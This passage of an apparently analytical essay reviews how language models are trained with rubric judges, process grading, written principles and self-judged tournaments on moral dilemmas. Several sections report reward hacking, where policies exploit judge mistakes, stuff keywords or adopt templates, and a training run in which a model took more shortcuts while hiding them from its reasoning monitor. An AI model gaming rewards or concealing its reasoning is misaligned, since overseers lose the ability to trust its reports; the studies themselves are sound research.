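The judge used during training was the small imitation of GPT-5 described in the previous section. It agreed with GPT-5 87 per cent of the time on the public cases but only 69 per cent of the time on the theory cases. If GPT-5 passes about seven in ten criteria on the theory cases, a judge that passed every criterion would agree with it about as often.

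Zhang and colleagues do not state whether this judge or GPT-5 produced the final scores. They describe the small model as the judge that "evaluates responses", which suggests that it scored answers both during training and in the final evaluation. If so, some of the improvement may come from answers that exploit the judge's mistakes, and the algorithm with the highest score may be the one that is best at finding them. They also do not report how they divided the cases between training and testing. If the two sets overlapped, a policy could have learned what particular rubrics reward.

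Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much a judge's mistakes can matter, using medical and scientific questions. They trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO. The judge was GPT-4o-mini in some runs and GPT-oss-120b, which *MoReBench* also uses, in others. Three stronger models from different companies then regraded the answers. Every 25 steps, the team took the criteria on which the policy had just started to earn credit and calculated the share, by weight, that all three regraders rejected.

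With GPT-4o-mini as judge, that share rose during training from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. By the end, most of the new credit the policy gained was unearned. With GPT-oss-120b as judge, the share stayed between 15 and 28 per cent and showed no upward trend. Policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weaker judge at similar, rising rates, so the problem is not confined to small models.

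GPT-4o-mini agreed with the regraders' majority on 83 per cent of medical criteria and 76 per cent of scientific ones, while GPT-oss-120b agreed with them on 92 per cent of both. The moral judge's agreement rate would fall between those of the two models on public cases and below both on theory cases. The comparison is rough, because Zhang and colleagues measured agreement with GPT-5 alone, on different material, after training their judge for the task. But it gives some reason to distrust the theory scores in particular, including DAPO's 0.76.

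Mahmoud and colleagues also sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type of mistake. In about a third, the criterion required two things and the judge gave credit for only one. Moral rubrics seem prone to this error, since Zhu and Lazar found that the philosopher-written criteria in *MoReBench* often contain more than one requirement. In the son's rubric, a judge might see that the survey mentions both the mother's request and her need to plan, and credit it with weighing one against the other. The survey's reward would then rise from 0.6 to 0.8 even though it did no weighing.

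### Why good moral answers look alike

Zhang and colleagues' second argument concerns how much good answers vary. For each question, they took 500 high-scoring answers, converted each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and plotted them in two dimensions. In the six cases they show, answers to mathematics problems form several separate clusters, while answers to moral dilemmas mostly fall into one. They infer that good moral reasoning uses a limited set of appropriate frameworks, which would explain why seeking a single peak works well.

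The clusters may reflect the rubrics more than morality. A mathematics reward checks only the final result, so a solution by algebra and a solution by geometry can both earn full marks. A *MoReBench* rubric checks the content of the whole answer against about 23 criteria. Any two answers that meet most of them must discuss many of the same things, so they will cluster even if one recommends telling the mother and the other recommends silence. A fairer comparison would also grade mathematics answers with a checklist of required steps, then test whether they cluster too.

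The map could also miss differences in the verdict. The model that converted the answers into numbers, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, by default processes only the first 256 word pieces, or roughly the first 200 words. If a long answer gives its verdict at the end, the verdict may not affect where the answer appears on the map.

### Six answers, one compromise

One printed example does show the verdicts. A brand has sent a fashion blogger an unreleased dress and promised career opportunities in return for a positive review, but the dress is poor. Zhang and colleagues give two answers from each of three policies, trained with FlowRL, DAPO and REINFORCE++. All six answers describe the situation, go through the pros and cons of two options, and decide on a version of the same compromise, in which the blogger publishes an honest but constructive review and contacts the brand privately. The answers differ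 in small ways. For instance, one suggests keeping a record of communications, and another mentions returning or exchanging the dress.

The paper describes this as "apparent multi-perspective consideration without substantive diversity", which fits the six answers. But they are weak evidence about the effects of training, because there are no answers from either model before training, and the template may already have been there. The dilemma is also fairly one-sided, since few people would defend a dishonest review in exchange for favours. Agreement on honesty may just be good judgment here, though six identical recommendations to the son would be more worrying.

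FlowRL produced the same compromise as the others. It spreads probability over whole texts, so two paraphrases of one recommendation count as different answers. A policy can therefore produce many different texts and still give everyone the same advice.

A checklist can produce this combination because it scores each answer separately. Considerations on both sides earn points, so training encourages breadth within an answer. But the reward doesn't depend on whether other answers to the same prompt recommend something else. A compromise has an extra advantage because it can meet criteria from both sides at once. For example, an honest but kind review can earn credit for protecting readers' trust and for looking after the blogger's career.

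Even when no compromise is available, a small bias in the judge can make one verdict dominate. Suppose the policy writes two equally good answers to the son, one leaning towards telling his mother and one towards silence, and both should score 1.0 on his rubric. The judge always accepts "ask her doctor to join you" as a next step, but accepts "wait, and see whether she raises it" only nine times in ten. The next step is worth 2 of the 10 positive points, so the answer leaning towards silence averages 0.98. Under the reward-maximising objective with λ = 0.01, the best policy multiplies the starting odds in favour of telling by e^(0.02 ÷ 0.01), or about 7.4. A policy that began evenly split would then recommend telling her 88 per cent of the time, though every answer would still include a thoughtful paragraph for each side.

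That calculation describes the optimum of the objective, which real training may not reach, and GRPO's rescaling of rewards would change the exact figure. Still, it shows that an answer that considers many sides of a dilemma is not evidence that the policy's verdicts vary from one answer to the next. Testing that requires sampling many answers to the same dilemma and counting the verdicts.

The models may not have needed to learn many new considerations. Zhu and Lazar asked small models to write their own rubrics for 100 *MoReBench* cases. Llama 3.1 8B's rubrics covered 86.2 per cent of the content of the human rubrics, but its ordinary answers scored only 53.5 against them. For Qwen 2.5 7B the figures were 83.1 and 58.4. Part of the gap may arise because a rubric has room for more points than an answer does. Still, it suggests that training could raise scores a good deal just by getting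 a model to mention more of what it already knows.

### When a higher score means worse advice

In medicine, that habit of mentioning more has made answers worse. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical policy they trained with the stronger judge to its starting model. The three regraders preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts when they had the rubrics, but preferred the starting model on 78.4 per cent when they didn't. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

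Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the cause is which criteria people write into rubrics. In the rubrics they analysed, 90.2 per cent of the weight was on criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. It is easier to list what an answer should include than to foresee all the ways it could be bloated or misleading. *MoReBench* has a similar imbalance. Zhang and colleagues' formula gives the few negative criteria extra influence, but it can't penalise a fault that the rubric writers didn't foresee.

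*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes more of the problem to adding up the criteria, which lets an answer miss the one decision that matters and make up the points with easy extras. The experiment trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and tracked two scores. Coverage measured how well answers met detailed checklists like those in training. Appropriateness measured whether they met separate criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as stating an emergency referral clearly. Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In reply to the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case.

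A test on the untrained model's answers shows why. Inserting the name of a checklist item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points. The team then changed one part of the training at a time.

| Training on the medical rubrics | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Criteria added up | 32.1 | 26.0 |
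| Criteria added up, answers 42% shorter | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall rating | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Shorter answers barely helped, so length was not the main cause. Combining the same criteria differently recovered about a third of the loss. In the last version, which the paper recommends, each group also includes a failure that cancels its credit, such as delaying urgent care. None of these versions restored appropriateness to the untrained model's level.

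The son's rubric shows how grouping would change the scores of moral answers. A developer might put four criteria into one group worth 10 points: the mother's request, the cost of silence, weighing the two, and the penalty for calling one side obvious. The next step would be a second group worth 2. The reasoned leaning still scores 1.0. The survey mentions both considerations but doesn't weigh them or suggest a next step, so it falls from 0.6 to 0. The firm verdict and the refusal earn only the points for the next step and score 0.17 each. Grouping improves the rubric by removing the reward for mentioning considerations without weighing them. But it also scores a refusal above a survey that might have helped the son think, so a weak policy that rarely writes a reasoned leaning could learn to refuse.

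These medical results don't show that moral training has the same effect. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, adding up criteria lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in general dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. Moral advice could resemble any of these. The medical pattern is a real possibility because the largest category of *MoReBench* criteria concerns identifying relevant considerations, which an answer can often do by naming them. It would also be harder to detect in moral advice, because contested dilemmas lack the independent check that researchers have when physicians agree, for example, that a feverish baby needs a prompt referral.

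### Templates and how to discourage them

A checklist can also reward an answer's layout. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained Qwen3-8B on medical and scientific rubrics and graded its answers throughout training with both the training judge and a stronger one. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak within 600 steps, while the training judge's score kept improving. Late answers consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every late science answer reached the length limit.

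Generic criteria help explain this. An item such as "well-organized" appears in many rubrics, so a single layout that satisfies it earns points on many prompts. Similarly, a response that describes the situation, lists pros and cons, and then gives a decision could earn points on moral criteria about clear reasoning, whatever the dilemma.

To address this, Yang and colleagues leave out a random 30 to 50 per cent of the criteria at each training step, using the same selection for every answer in a group so their scores remain comparable. A template then no longer earns the same points every time. On science questions, the stronger judge's average score late in training was 57.4 when half the criteria were left out, compared with 50.4 when all were used, and the answers stayed more varied. The score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, so the method slowed the decline but did not stop it.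 Developers can also repair faulty criteria before training starts, as *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes.

It would help to know which of a judge's biases a policy trained on moral dilemmas learns to exploit first. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) built a training environment for questions of this kind, where they plant a known bias in the judge and observe when the policy begins to exploit it. It would be useful to plant a slight preference for confident verdicts and compare the results with those from a slight preference for cautious ones.

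### Arguing the other side

A model that gives everyone the same verdict by default might still argue the opposite case when a user asks. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether models keep that ability after one-sided training. They used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, with options representing opposite ends of a cultural scale such as individualism versus collectivism, and trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to choose one end.

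Models trained directly on the chosen answers soon picked the trained side on nearly all new questions, including those about work and family, two subjects left out of training. As training went on, they also stopped following explicit instructions to answer from the other side. In most of these failures, the model could no longer identify which option matched the view it had been told to take. A little extra training on that recognition task alone raised Llama's scores on both recognizing the right option and following the instructions from near zero to over 90 per cent, and mostly left its default view in place.

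These questions are about cultural values, and the training used no rubrics, but the questions are close to some moral disagreements. A family that puts harmony ahead of individual autonomy may want help deciding how to keep the mother's illness from her kindly. A model that can no longer reason from that outlook would serve them badly, however many considerations it lists. Checklist training would probably cause a slower loss, if it causes one at all, because a rubric favours one side only by accident. The rising theory scores in Zhang and colleagues' experiment are mildly reassuring, since those cases require a model to adopt an assigned outlook. But the judge was least reliable on that set of cases, and the models may have trained on similar ones.

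Dierking and colleagues also propose a way to protect minority views directly. The developer chooses a target mix of stances, another model classifies the stance of each answer, and training penalises the policy when its overall mix moves away from the target. Unlike FlowRL, this method doesn't count paraphrases of one verdict as variety. In preliminary tests with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it moved the mix of views on one cultural scale closer to its target while the model learned to favour one end of a second scale.

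For moral dilemmas, someone would have to choose the target mix of verdicts, and it would have to differ between contested and settled cases. In a settled case, such as a son who hides his mother's prognosis to protect his inheritance, nearly every answer should oppose him. A mix of verdicts also doesn't make any single answer more open. A policy could match a 50–50 target exactly by telling half of all sons that they must speak and the other half that they must keep silent, with complete certainty each time.

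## Grading the reasoning instead of the verdict

*MoReBench* needed 53 experts to write its checklists, and a developer with a new set of dilemmas would need new checklists. Process-quality grading avoids most of that work. A judge reads the model's reasoning and scores it by the same general standards for every dilemma, whatever the verdict. These standards might include whether the considerations are relevant, whether the model weighs them against each other, whether the argument is coherent, and whether the conclusion fits the reasons.

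Suppose a judge rates three of the answers to the son from 0 to 3 on each standard. (The refusal has no reasoning to rate.) These ratings would be plausible:

| | Firm verdict | Reasoned leaning | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Weighing | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Coherence | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Fit | 3 | 3 | 0 or 3 |
| Total | 7 | 11 | 6 or 9 |

The survey scores higher than the firm verdict if the judge counts "only you can weigh these" as a conclusion that fits the reasons, and lower if not. With a checklist, an expert would have settled this in writing and a reviewer could have objected. Without one, the judge decides, perhaps differently from one answer to the next.

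Rewarding coherence and fit also favours narrow arguments. An answer with only one consideration can hardly contradict itself, and its conclusion nearly always fits the reasoning. Each further consideration makes both standards harder to meet. Rewarding relevance and weighing favours broader arguments, so the balance among the four standards affects how decisive the policy becomes.

General standards have a clear advantage over a checklist because they still apply when the details of a dilemma change. If the son wants to hide the prognosis to protect his inheritance, a good judge can see that the reasons now support a firm answer, without anyone rewriting the criteria.

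### Why steps are easier to check in mathematics

In 2023, researchers at OpenAI applied process grading to mathematics. They collected about 800,000 human labels on individual steps in solutions to maths problems, and trained a model to estimate the probability that each step was correct. They scored a whole solution by multiplying these probabilities. This suits mathematics because a step such as dividing both sides by 3 is either valid or invalid, and later steps don't change that. One invalid step can also ruin a proof, so it makes sense for one low probability to pull down the whole score.

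Moral reasons are harder to check one at a time. The mother's old request is a good reason for silence, but it matters much less if she now asks whether she is dying. That step alone doesn't show how much weight the request should carry. A step grader also can't assess a consideration that the response omits. For example, both statements in the firm verdict are defensible, but its main fault is that it omits her request.

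Multiplying the step scores would make this worse. If a judge gives every step in a moral argument a 0.9 chance of being sound, an argument with two steps scores 0.81 and one with ten steps scores 0.35. A policy trained on that score would learn to leave considerations out.

Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, describes feedback that lets later facts override earlier reasons. The learner is a simulated agent that has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. It stores rules that link facts to obligations, such as rescuing anyone in the water, and a priority order for when obligations conflict. If the agent ignores a drowning person, a moral judge tells it that it had a reason to attempt a rescue, and the agent adds the corresponding rule.

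Dargasz argues that this approach doesn't presuppose an ethical ground truth, since the judge can be a group of people with a stake in the system. That is plausible for collecting reasons, but the judge's feedback also shapes the priority order, which decides the hard cases, so in those cases the judge's priorities serve as the ground truth. In one of Dargasz's examples, an agent pushes one person off a bridge to save another because it ranks rescuing people above not pushing them, a ranking many people would reject.

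### Training on a judge's comparisons

In *Training Ethical Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, Duarte-Vasquez, Thapa and colleagues (2026) tried process grading without checklists on a language model. They trained a separate policy for each of the five categories of scenarios in ETHICS. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro read pairs of justifications for the same scenario and chose the one that was more persuasive, more appropriate to the context and closer to the relevant theory's way of reasoning. The researchers trained a small reward model to predict these choices and used its scores to train the policy, Flan-T5-XL. In a second version, OpenAI's GPT-oss supplied the rewards directly.

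Before this stage, the policy had learned from labelled examples. The table shows the percentage of its verdicts that matched the human labels in four of the categories.

| | Before training | After labelled examples | After rewards from the small model | After rewards from GPT-oss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense morality | 52.0 | 62.7 | 52.3 | 51.3 |
| Virtue ethics | 55.5 | 78.6 | 56.4 | 56.6 |
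| Justice | 57.9 | 61.5 | 59.5 | 57.0 |
| Deontology | 51.2 | 48.5 | 51.9 | 51.4 |

In the fifth category, utilitarianism, accuracy rose from 33 to 97 per cent and fell back to about 33, though a pattern in the order of the options probably inflated the 97 per cent figure. Reinforcement learning removed most of what the labelled examples had taught. Since many ETHICS scenarios are settled cases, this is a warning to developers that training on the quality of reasoning can make a policy worse at easy questions.

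Duarte-Vasquez and colleagues blame reward hacking, but more likely the training failed to optimise the reward. They found that the reward models gave low scores even to good justifications, and suggest that the policy got higher scores by going back to generic answers. A policy that hacks its reward should score higher after training. In their own comparisons, however, the small reward models rated the policy lower after it was trained on their scores than before. This happened in all five categories, narrowly in virtue ethics and justice and by a wide margin in the other three.

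The reward models also had problems. The trained model preferred the justification labelled as worse in about 94 per cent of test pairs in justice and 71 per cent in virtue ethics. The paper counts these results as successes because the justifications labelled as worse were more detailed. A policy that did learn from such a model might learn to add detail. In every test pair, the justification labelled as better came from Gemini and the other from Llama 2, so a reward model could do well outside justice and virtue ethics by recognising Gemini's style.

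### MoralReason and its answer key

In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2026) replace the judge with a simple formula. Their 680 scenarios come from an earlier dataset, MoralChoice, and are ones where human annotators disagreed about which of two actions was better. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned through each scenario three times: as a utilitarian, as a deontologist, who asks what duty requires, and as a virtue ethicist, who asks what a good person would do. Claude's choices became the labels. In one scenario, a wounded enemy soldier cannot fight now but soon will. The utilitarian label is to kill him, and the other two are to refuse.

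The theories disagreed on 171 scenarios. An and Du used 119 of these for training and 50 for testing, and trained a separate copy of Qwen3-4B-Base for each theory, using GRPO with four answers per group. The reward for an answer is:

reward = verdict score + keyword score

The verdict score is +3 if the chosen action matches the theory's label, −1 if it doesn't, and −3 if the answer makes no clear decision. The keyword score is 0.3 for each of the theory's keywords in the reasoning, up to a total of 2. The project page for *MoralReason* (2026) gives utility, duty and virtue as examples of the concepts these keywords express.

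The cap prevents vocabulary from outweighing the verdict, since an answer with the wrong verdict earns at most −1 + 2 = 1, while a matching verdict with no keywords earns 3. But GRPO compares answers within a group, so once all four verdicts match the label, only keywords can separate the answers. Rewards of 3.0, 3.0, 3.3 and 3.3 give advantages of −1, −1, +1 and +1, so GRPO reinforces one extra keyword as strongly as it reinforces a correct verdict in an evenly split group. As the policy's verdicts improve, more of its training rewards vocabulary, until its answers reach the cap at seven keywords. The formula also doesn't check how an answer uses the keywords, so "Duty is beside the point" would earn as much as a serious argument from duty.

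The penalty for indecision has a larger effect on openness. Suppose the utilitarian label for the son's question is "tell her". The firm verdict then gets a verdict score of 3, an answer that recommends silence gets −1, and the survey and the refusal each get −3. A policy that guesses, and matches the label with probability p, averages 3p − (1 − p) = 4p − 1. This is never below −1, so even a guess that is certain to be wrong scores higher than an honest survey. The reasoned leaning gets 3 if the program that extracts decisions can interpret "I lean towards telling her", and −3 if it can't.

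An and Du tested the trained models on unseen scenarios, with a prompt that named no theory. They measured the results with an alignment score:

alignment score for a theory = exp(s ÷ τ) ÷ sum of exp(s ÷ τ) over all three theories

Here s is roughly the share of the model's choices that match the theory's labels, and τ controls how much the formula stretches differences between theories. The utilitarian score rose from 0.207 to 0.964, and the deontological score from 0.207 to 0.657. The virtue score started at 0.586 and never improved.

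These gains are not changes in the percentage of matching verdicts. If τ were 0.1, for example, the starting model would have matched virtue ethics only about 10 percentage points more often than the other theories, and the utilitarian model would have matched utilitarianism about 40 points more often than the other theories. The reported scores are also each run's best on the 50 test scenarios, so they are somewhat inflated. The deontological model's score peaked halfway through training and then declined.

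An and Du interpret the starting scores as a bias towards virtue ethics. A simpler explanation may be that the model usually picks whichever action most theories support. An and Du's agreement rates imply that virtue ethics was outnumbered two to one in only about one in ten of the 171 disagreements, while utilitarianism was outnumbered in more than half. A model that usually sided with the majority would therefore appear biased towards virtue ethics.

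The experiment is good evidence of steerability, since a short training run changed a small model's default verdicts on new scenarios. It is not evidence of openness, because the training treated Claude's labels as the correct answers for each theory and penalised doubt more heavily than error. Human annotators had found the scenarios ambiguous, but the model learned to treat them as unambiguous. Someone who asks the utilitarian model about the wounded soldier will probably get a utilitarian verdict even if they didn't ask for one.

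### Grading against written principles

Another option is to write the standards down as principles that the judge applies to every answer. Anthropic introduced this method, called constitutional AI, in 2022. As Duarte-Vasquez and colleagues summarise it, a model first criticises and revises answers using a written constitution, then trains on an AI's comparisons between pairs of answers.

Anthropic's researchers found that the judge could be overconfident. When it reasoned step by step before comparing two answers, it usually declared one of them better, so it gave probabilities close to 0 or 100 per cent. Training on those probabilities produced more extreme answers, and limiting the probabilities to between 40 and 60 per cent led to better behaviour. The prompts were mostly about harmful requests, but a judge of moral dilemmas might also be nearly certain about a close call between the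 survey and the reasoned leaning.

Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in December 2024, teaches a model the text of the company's safety policies so that it can recall and apply the relevant passages when it reasons. A judge with access to the same policies then scores the model's answers. This works best when it is fairly clear how a rule applies, as with refusing to help with a crime. A principle like "respect people's wishes" is much less useful to the judge on the son's question, because his mother's old wish may no longer be what she wants.

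Google used a method loosely inspired by constitutional AI for its early Gemini models. A language model revised responses and chose between them, using variants of Google's content policy as the constitution. Google then trained the new model to imitate the results, so the constitution shaped its training without providing a reward.

In November 2025, Anthropic explained that it rewards Claude for answers that fit a set of written character traits, some of which apply directly to contested political questions. One is a willingness to make the strongest case for positions Claude doesn't hold. Another is reticence about its own opinions on issues such as abortion. The description leaves out how much each trait counts. A judge who followed the second trait would score a fair survey of views on abortion above an answer that leaned to one side, however well reasoned.

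Anthropic also measured its models' even-handedness with 1,350 pairs of prompts, each pair requesting the same task from opposing political perspectives. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94. Comparing paired answers can reveal a bias that neither answer shows alone, such as when a model writes an enthusiastic essay for one side and three reluctant paragraphs for the other. Two equally one-sided essays would still pass, so Anthropic also counted how often answers acknowledged opposing views. These figures were much lower, at 46 per cent for Opus 4.1 and 28 per cent for Sonnet 4.5.

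OpenAI published its own test of political bias in October 2025, with about 500 prompts. The faults it measures include presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. By these standards, a fair survey of views scores well and a refusal scores badly, while a reasoned leaning on a political question would count as a personal opinion. Both companies designed their standards for politics, but if a judge also applied them to private dilemmas, training would push the policy towards surveying views in cases like the son's.

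### Should the judge read the hidden reasoning?

A developer has to decide whether the judge should read a reasoning model's working, its answer or both. Users often see only a summary of the working. The working seems the natural place to reward open-mindedness, because that is where a model might settle on a verdict or dismiss an objection too quickly, but doing so only helps if the working shapes the answer.

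*MoReBench* found a weak link between models' scores for their thinking traces and their scores for final answers. Across 14 models, the correlation was 0.47 after correcting for length. If the two scores were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong would still appear about 8 per cent of the time in a sample this small (p = 0.08). Without the length correction, the correlation was only 0.21 (p = 0.47).

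Even the higher figure may be inflated. The correction divides both scores by length, so it can create a correlation by itself if models with long traces also write long answers. For closed models such as GPT-5, the traces tend to be generated summaries of the model's actual reasoning. A comparison between models also can't show whether better reasoning leads a given model to a better answer.

Rewarding a model's chain of thought can also change what the model writes there without changing what it does. OpenAI hid the chain of thought from the judge during the reinforcement learning stage of deliberative alignment, partly to avoid encouraging deceptive reasoning. The tournament in the next section also hides it.

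Google measured this effect in a small training run, not part of any production model, in which it accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Wording about shortcuts fell by 61 per cent during training, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

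For a rough estimate from these figures, suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them silently. A 26 per cent rise would bring the total to 126 at the end, about 46 of them silent. Silent shortcuts would then have roughly quadrupled, while disclosed ones fell only from 89 to 80. The model still disclosed most of its shortcuts, but a monitor relying on its reasoning would have missed far more than before. In a comparable run where the penalty couldn't affect the reasoning, wording about shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline in such wording.

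A developer might want to penalise dogmatic reasoning about moral dilemmas, for example by deducting points when it calls one side "obviously" right. If something else in the reward favours telling the mother, the policy could drop the word and seem more open while still recommending that she be told every time. The penalty would also punish justified firmness in the inheritance case, as the checklist's penalty for the same word would.

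The comparison with Google's run is limited, though, because shortcuts can raise a model's score on a task, which gave the policy a reason to keep taking them, while dogmatism might not raise the score by itself. If the reward for the answer doesn't favour either verdict or a confident tone, penalising dogmatic reasoning might improve the thinking. But the model could also avoid the penalty by deleting a few dogmatic phrases, which is a smaller change than learning to weigh reasons. Rewarding open-minded reasoning has the same weakness, since a model could learn to write a paragraph of doubt before every verdict without changing how it reaches them.

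A developer can test whether a model's reasoning influenced its verdict without relying on how the reasoning sounds. One test is to remove the passage about the mother's request, let the model continue from there many times, and count the verdicts. If the verdict never changes, the passage probably had no influence on it.

Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose rewarding the link between working and output directly. Their reward increases with the mutual information between the two, which measures how much reading the working reduces uncertainty about the output:

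mutual information = uncertainty about the output − uncertainty that remains after reading the working

This method needs no labels and no monitor to judge the content. Bakker and Anwar tested it on three models whose reasoning had become less useful to monitors, in one case because training had taught the model to hide things from a monitor. Monitorability improved in all three, and their reasoning became more consistent with their output.

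For moral dilemmas, such a reward would encourage honest reasoning more than open-minded reasoning. Suppose the output is just the verdict on the son's question. If a policy recommends disclosure half the time and silence half the time, and its reasoning always reveals which is coming, it has one bit of mutual information, the maximum for two options. It gets the full bit whether it weighs the mother's request carefully each time or picks a side at random and defends it dogmatically. A policy that always recommends disclosure gets zero, however carefully it reasons, because its verdict is certain in advance.

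## Rewarding arguments that win a self-judged tournament

Deciding which of two arguments is better is often easier than grading each one. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) of Google DeepMind had a small model write competing arguments about moral dilemmas, pick the winners itself, and learn to write more like them. They reasoned that a model that argues well should also judge well. Training made the model's verdicts firmer and steadier, but the model did no better than before, or slightly worse, on three measures of moral judgment.

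### Dilemmas without a compromise

The training dilemmas came from four novels: *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment*. A larger model, Google's Gemma-4 31B, read them in chunks and extracted 185 dilemmas. It also wrote each dilemma's situation and two competing duties as statements in formal logic. The logic solver Z3 then checked that each duty could be met in that situation, but not both together, and 156 dilemmas passed.

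The purpose was to exclude dilemmas with an easy compromise, because a policy could earn reward just by proposing it. All six answers about the fashion blogger's review proposed a compromise of roughly this kind.

The check depends on how well the extracting model translated the story. The model's prompt suggested writing the duties as opposites, such as "X" and "not X", which can never both be true. The son's question would pass if written as "tell her" and "do not tell her", even though he could start by asking his mother how much she wants to know. The prompt's worked example, about a man who steals bread for a starving child, would fail because its description of the situation already includes the theft, so nothing he does could satisfy the duty not to steal. The logic also treats every duty as absolute, so it can't represent one duty outweighing another, as De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues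 acknowledge.

Each dilemma appeared in five prompts, one per ethical framework, for a total of 780 prompts. The frameworks were Kantian ethics, utilitarianism, virtue ethics, care ethics (which emphasises relationships and dependence) and social contract theory (which concerns what rules people could agree to live by). Each prompt instructed the model to act as a scholar of the framework and give a "clear, principled, and justified recommendation". An answer like the survey would therefore have broken the instructions before judging began.

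### Fifty-six judgments per prompt

The policy was Gemma-4 4B, a small open model. It wrote eight answers to each prompt, each with hidden reasoning followed by a visible argument. The same model then judged the answers using its current weights, so the judge changed as the policy did.

Eight answers make 28 pairs. The judge compared each pair twice, swapping the order the second time, which gave 56 judgments per prompt. It applied fifteen standards in three groups: logic, rhetoric, and dialectic (whether an argument helps to resolve the issue and answers likely objections). It then named a winner for each group and an overall winner, but only the overall verdict affected the reward.

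When the judge preferred a different answer after the swap, the researchers called this a presentation flip and counted it as a tie. A judge that always chose whichever answer came first would therefore produce 28 ties and no reward differences except those due to length. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) also has a judge compare answers in both orders, but drops tied answers from training. Keeping the ties preserves some evidence that the two answers are about equally good.

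### From wins to advantages

To turn wins and ties into scores, De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues used the Rao–Kupper model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1967. It gives each answer a strength s, and the probability that answer i beats answer j is:

P(i beats j) = exp(sᵢ) ÷ (exp(sᵢ) + ν × exp(sⱼ))

The parameter ν is greater than 1 and sets how common ties are. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses ν = 3. With that value, two equally strong answers each win a quarter of the time and tie half the time. If one answer is stronger by 1, it wins about 48 per cent of the time, loses 11 per cent and ties the rest.

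The fitting procedure finds the strengths that best explain all 28 results. An answer that won every comparison would get an infinite strength, so the procedure also pulls every strength gently towards the average. The reward and advantage are then:

reward = strength − 0.3 × (length − mean length) ÷ standard deviation of lengths

advantage = reward − mean reward of the other answers

Suppose a group has only four answers. Two have a strength of 0.5 and two have a strength of −0.5. In each pair, one answer is 500 tokens (word pieces) long and the other is 300.

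| Answer | Strength | Length | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and long | 0.5 | 500 | 0.2 | +0.27 |
| Strong and short | 0.5 | 300 | 0.8 | +1.07 |
| Weak and long | −0.5 | 500 | −0.8 | −1.07 |
| Weak and short | −0.5 | 300 | −0.2 | −0.27 |

Training reinforces the short strong answer four times as much as the long one. But the penalty only compares answers within a group. If all four answers doubled in length, the rewards would stay the same, so the penalty can't stop a policy from gradually writing longer answers to everything.

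*Back to Basics* (2024) trains language models on human feedback using leave-one-out, which compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the others. Unlike standard GRPO, this method doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so it avoids most of GRPO's amplification of small gaps. The near-tied rewards of 0.60, 0.61, 0.60 and 0.61 would produce advantages of about ±0.007 instead of ±1.

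However, pairwise comparison can bring that amplification back, because a narrow win counts as much as a clear one. If the judge slightly but reliably prefers confident wording, the more confident of two equally good answers wins in both orders, and the formula scores it as the stronger answer.

The researchers masked the hidden reasoning so that the advantage acted only on the words of the visible argument. The reward therefore did not directly make any word of the reasoning more or less likely. They did this because rewarding a model's output can still put pressure on its reasoning. The penalty for drifting from the starting model applied to both the reasoning and the argument.

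### How well the judge matched people

The researchers tested the judge on 15,000 pairs of human-written arguments. Crowd workers had already rated the quality of each argument from 0 to 1. The researchers counted a pair as decided if the judge chose the same argument whichever one came first.

| | 4B judge, before training | 31B judge |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs left undecided | 33.5% | 10.7% |
| Agreement with people, all decided pairs | 78.5% | 80.4% |
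| Agreement where ratings differed by 0.25 or less | 55.0% | 57.1% |
| Agreement where ratings differed by more than 0.75 | 93.3% | 95.0% |

On close pairs, both judges agreed with the human ratings barely more often than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The 4B judge also gave contradictory verdicts on 35 per cent of these pairs when the order of the arguments changed. Some of the disagreement may come from noise in the human ratings, since two arguments with nearly equal scores may not have a real winner.

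Comparisons between answers of similar quality probably matter most in the tournament, because one model's eight answers to the same prompt are likely to be about equally good. As with near-tied scores, the danger is a consistent preference for a certain writing style rather than random mistakes.

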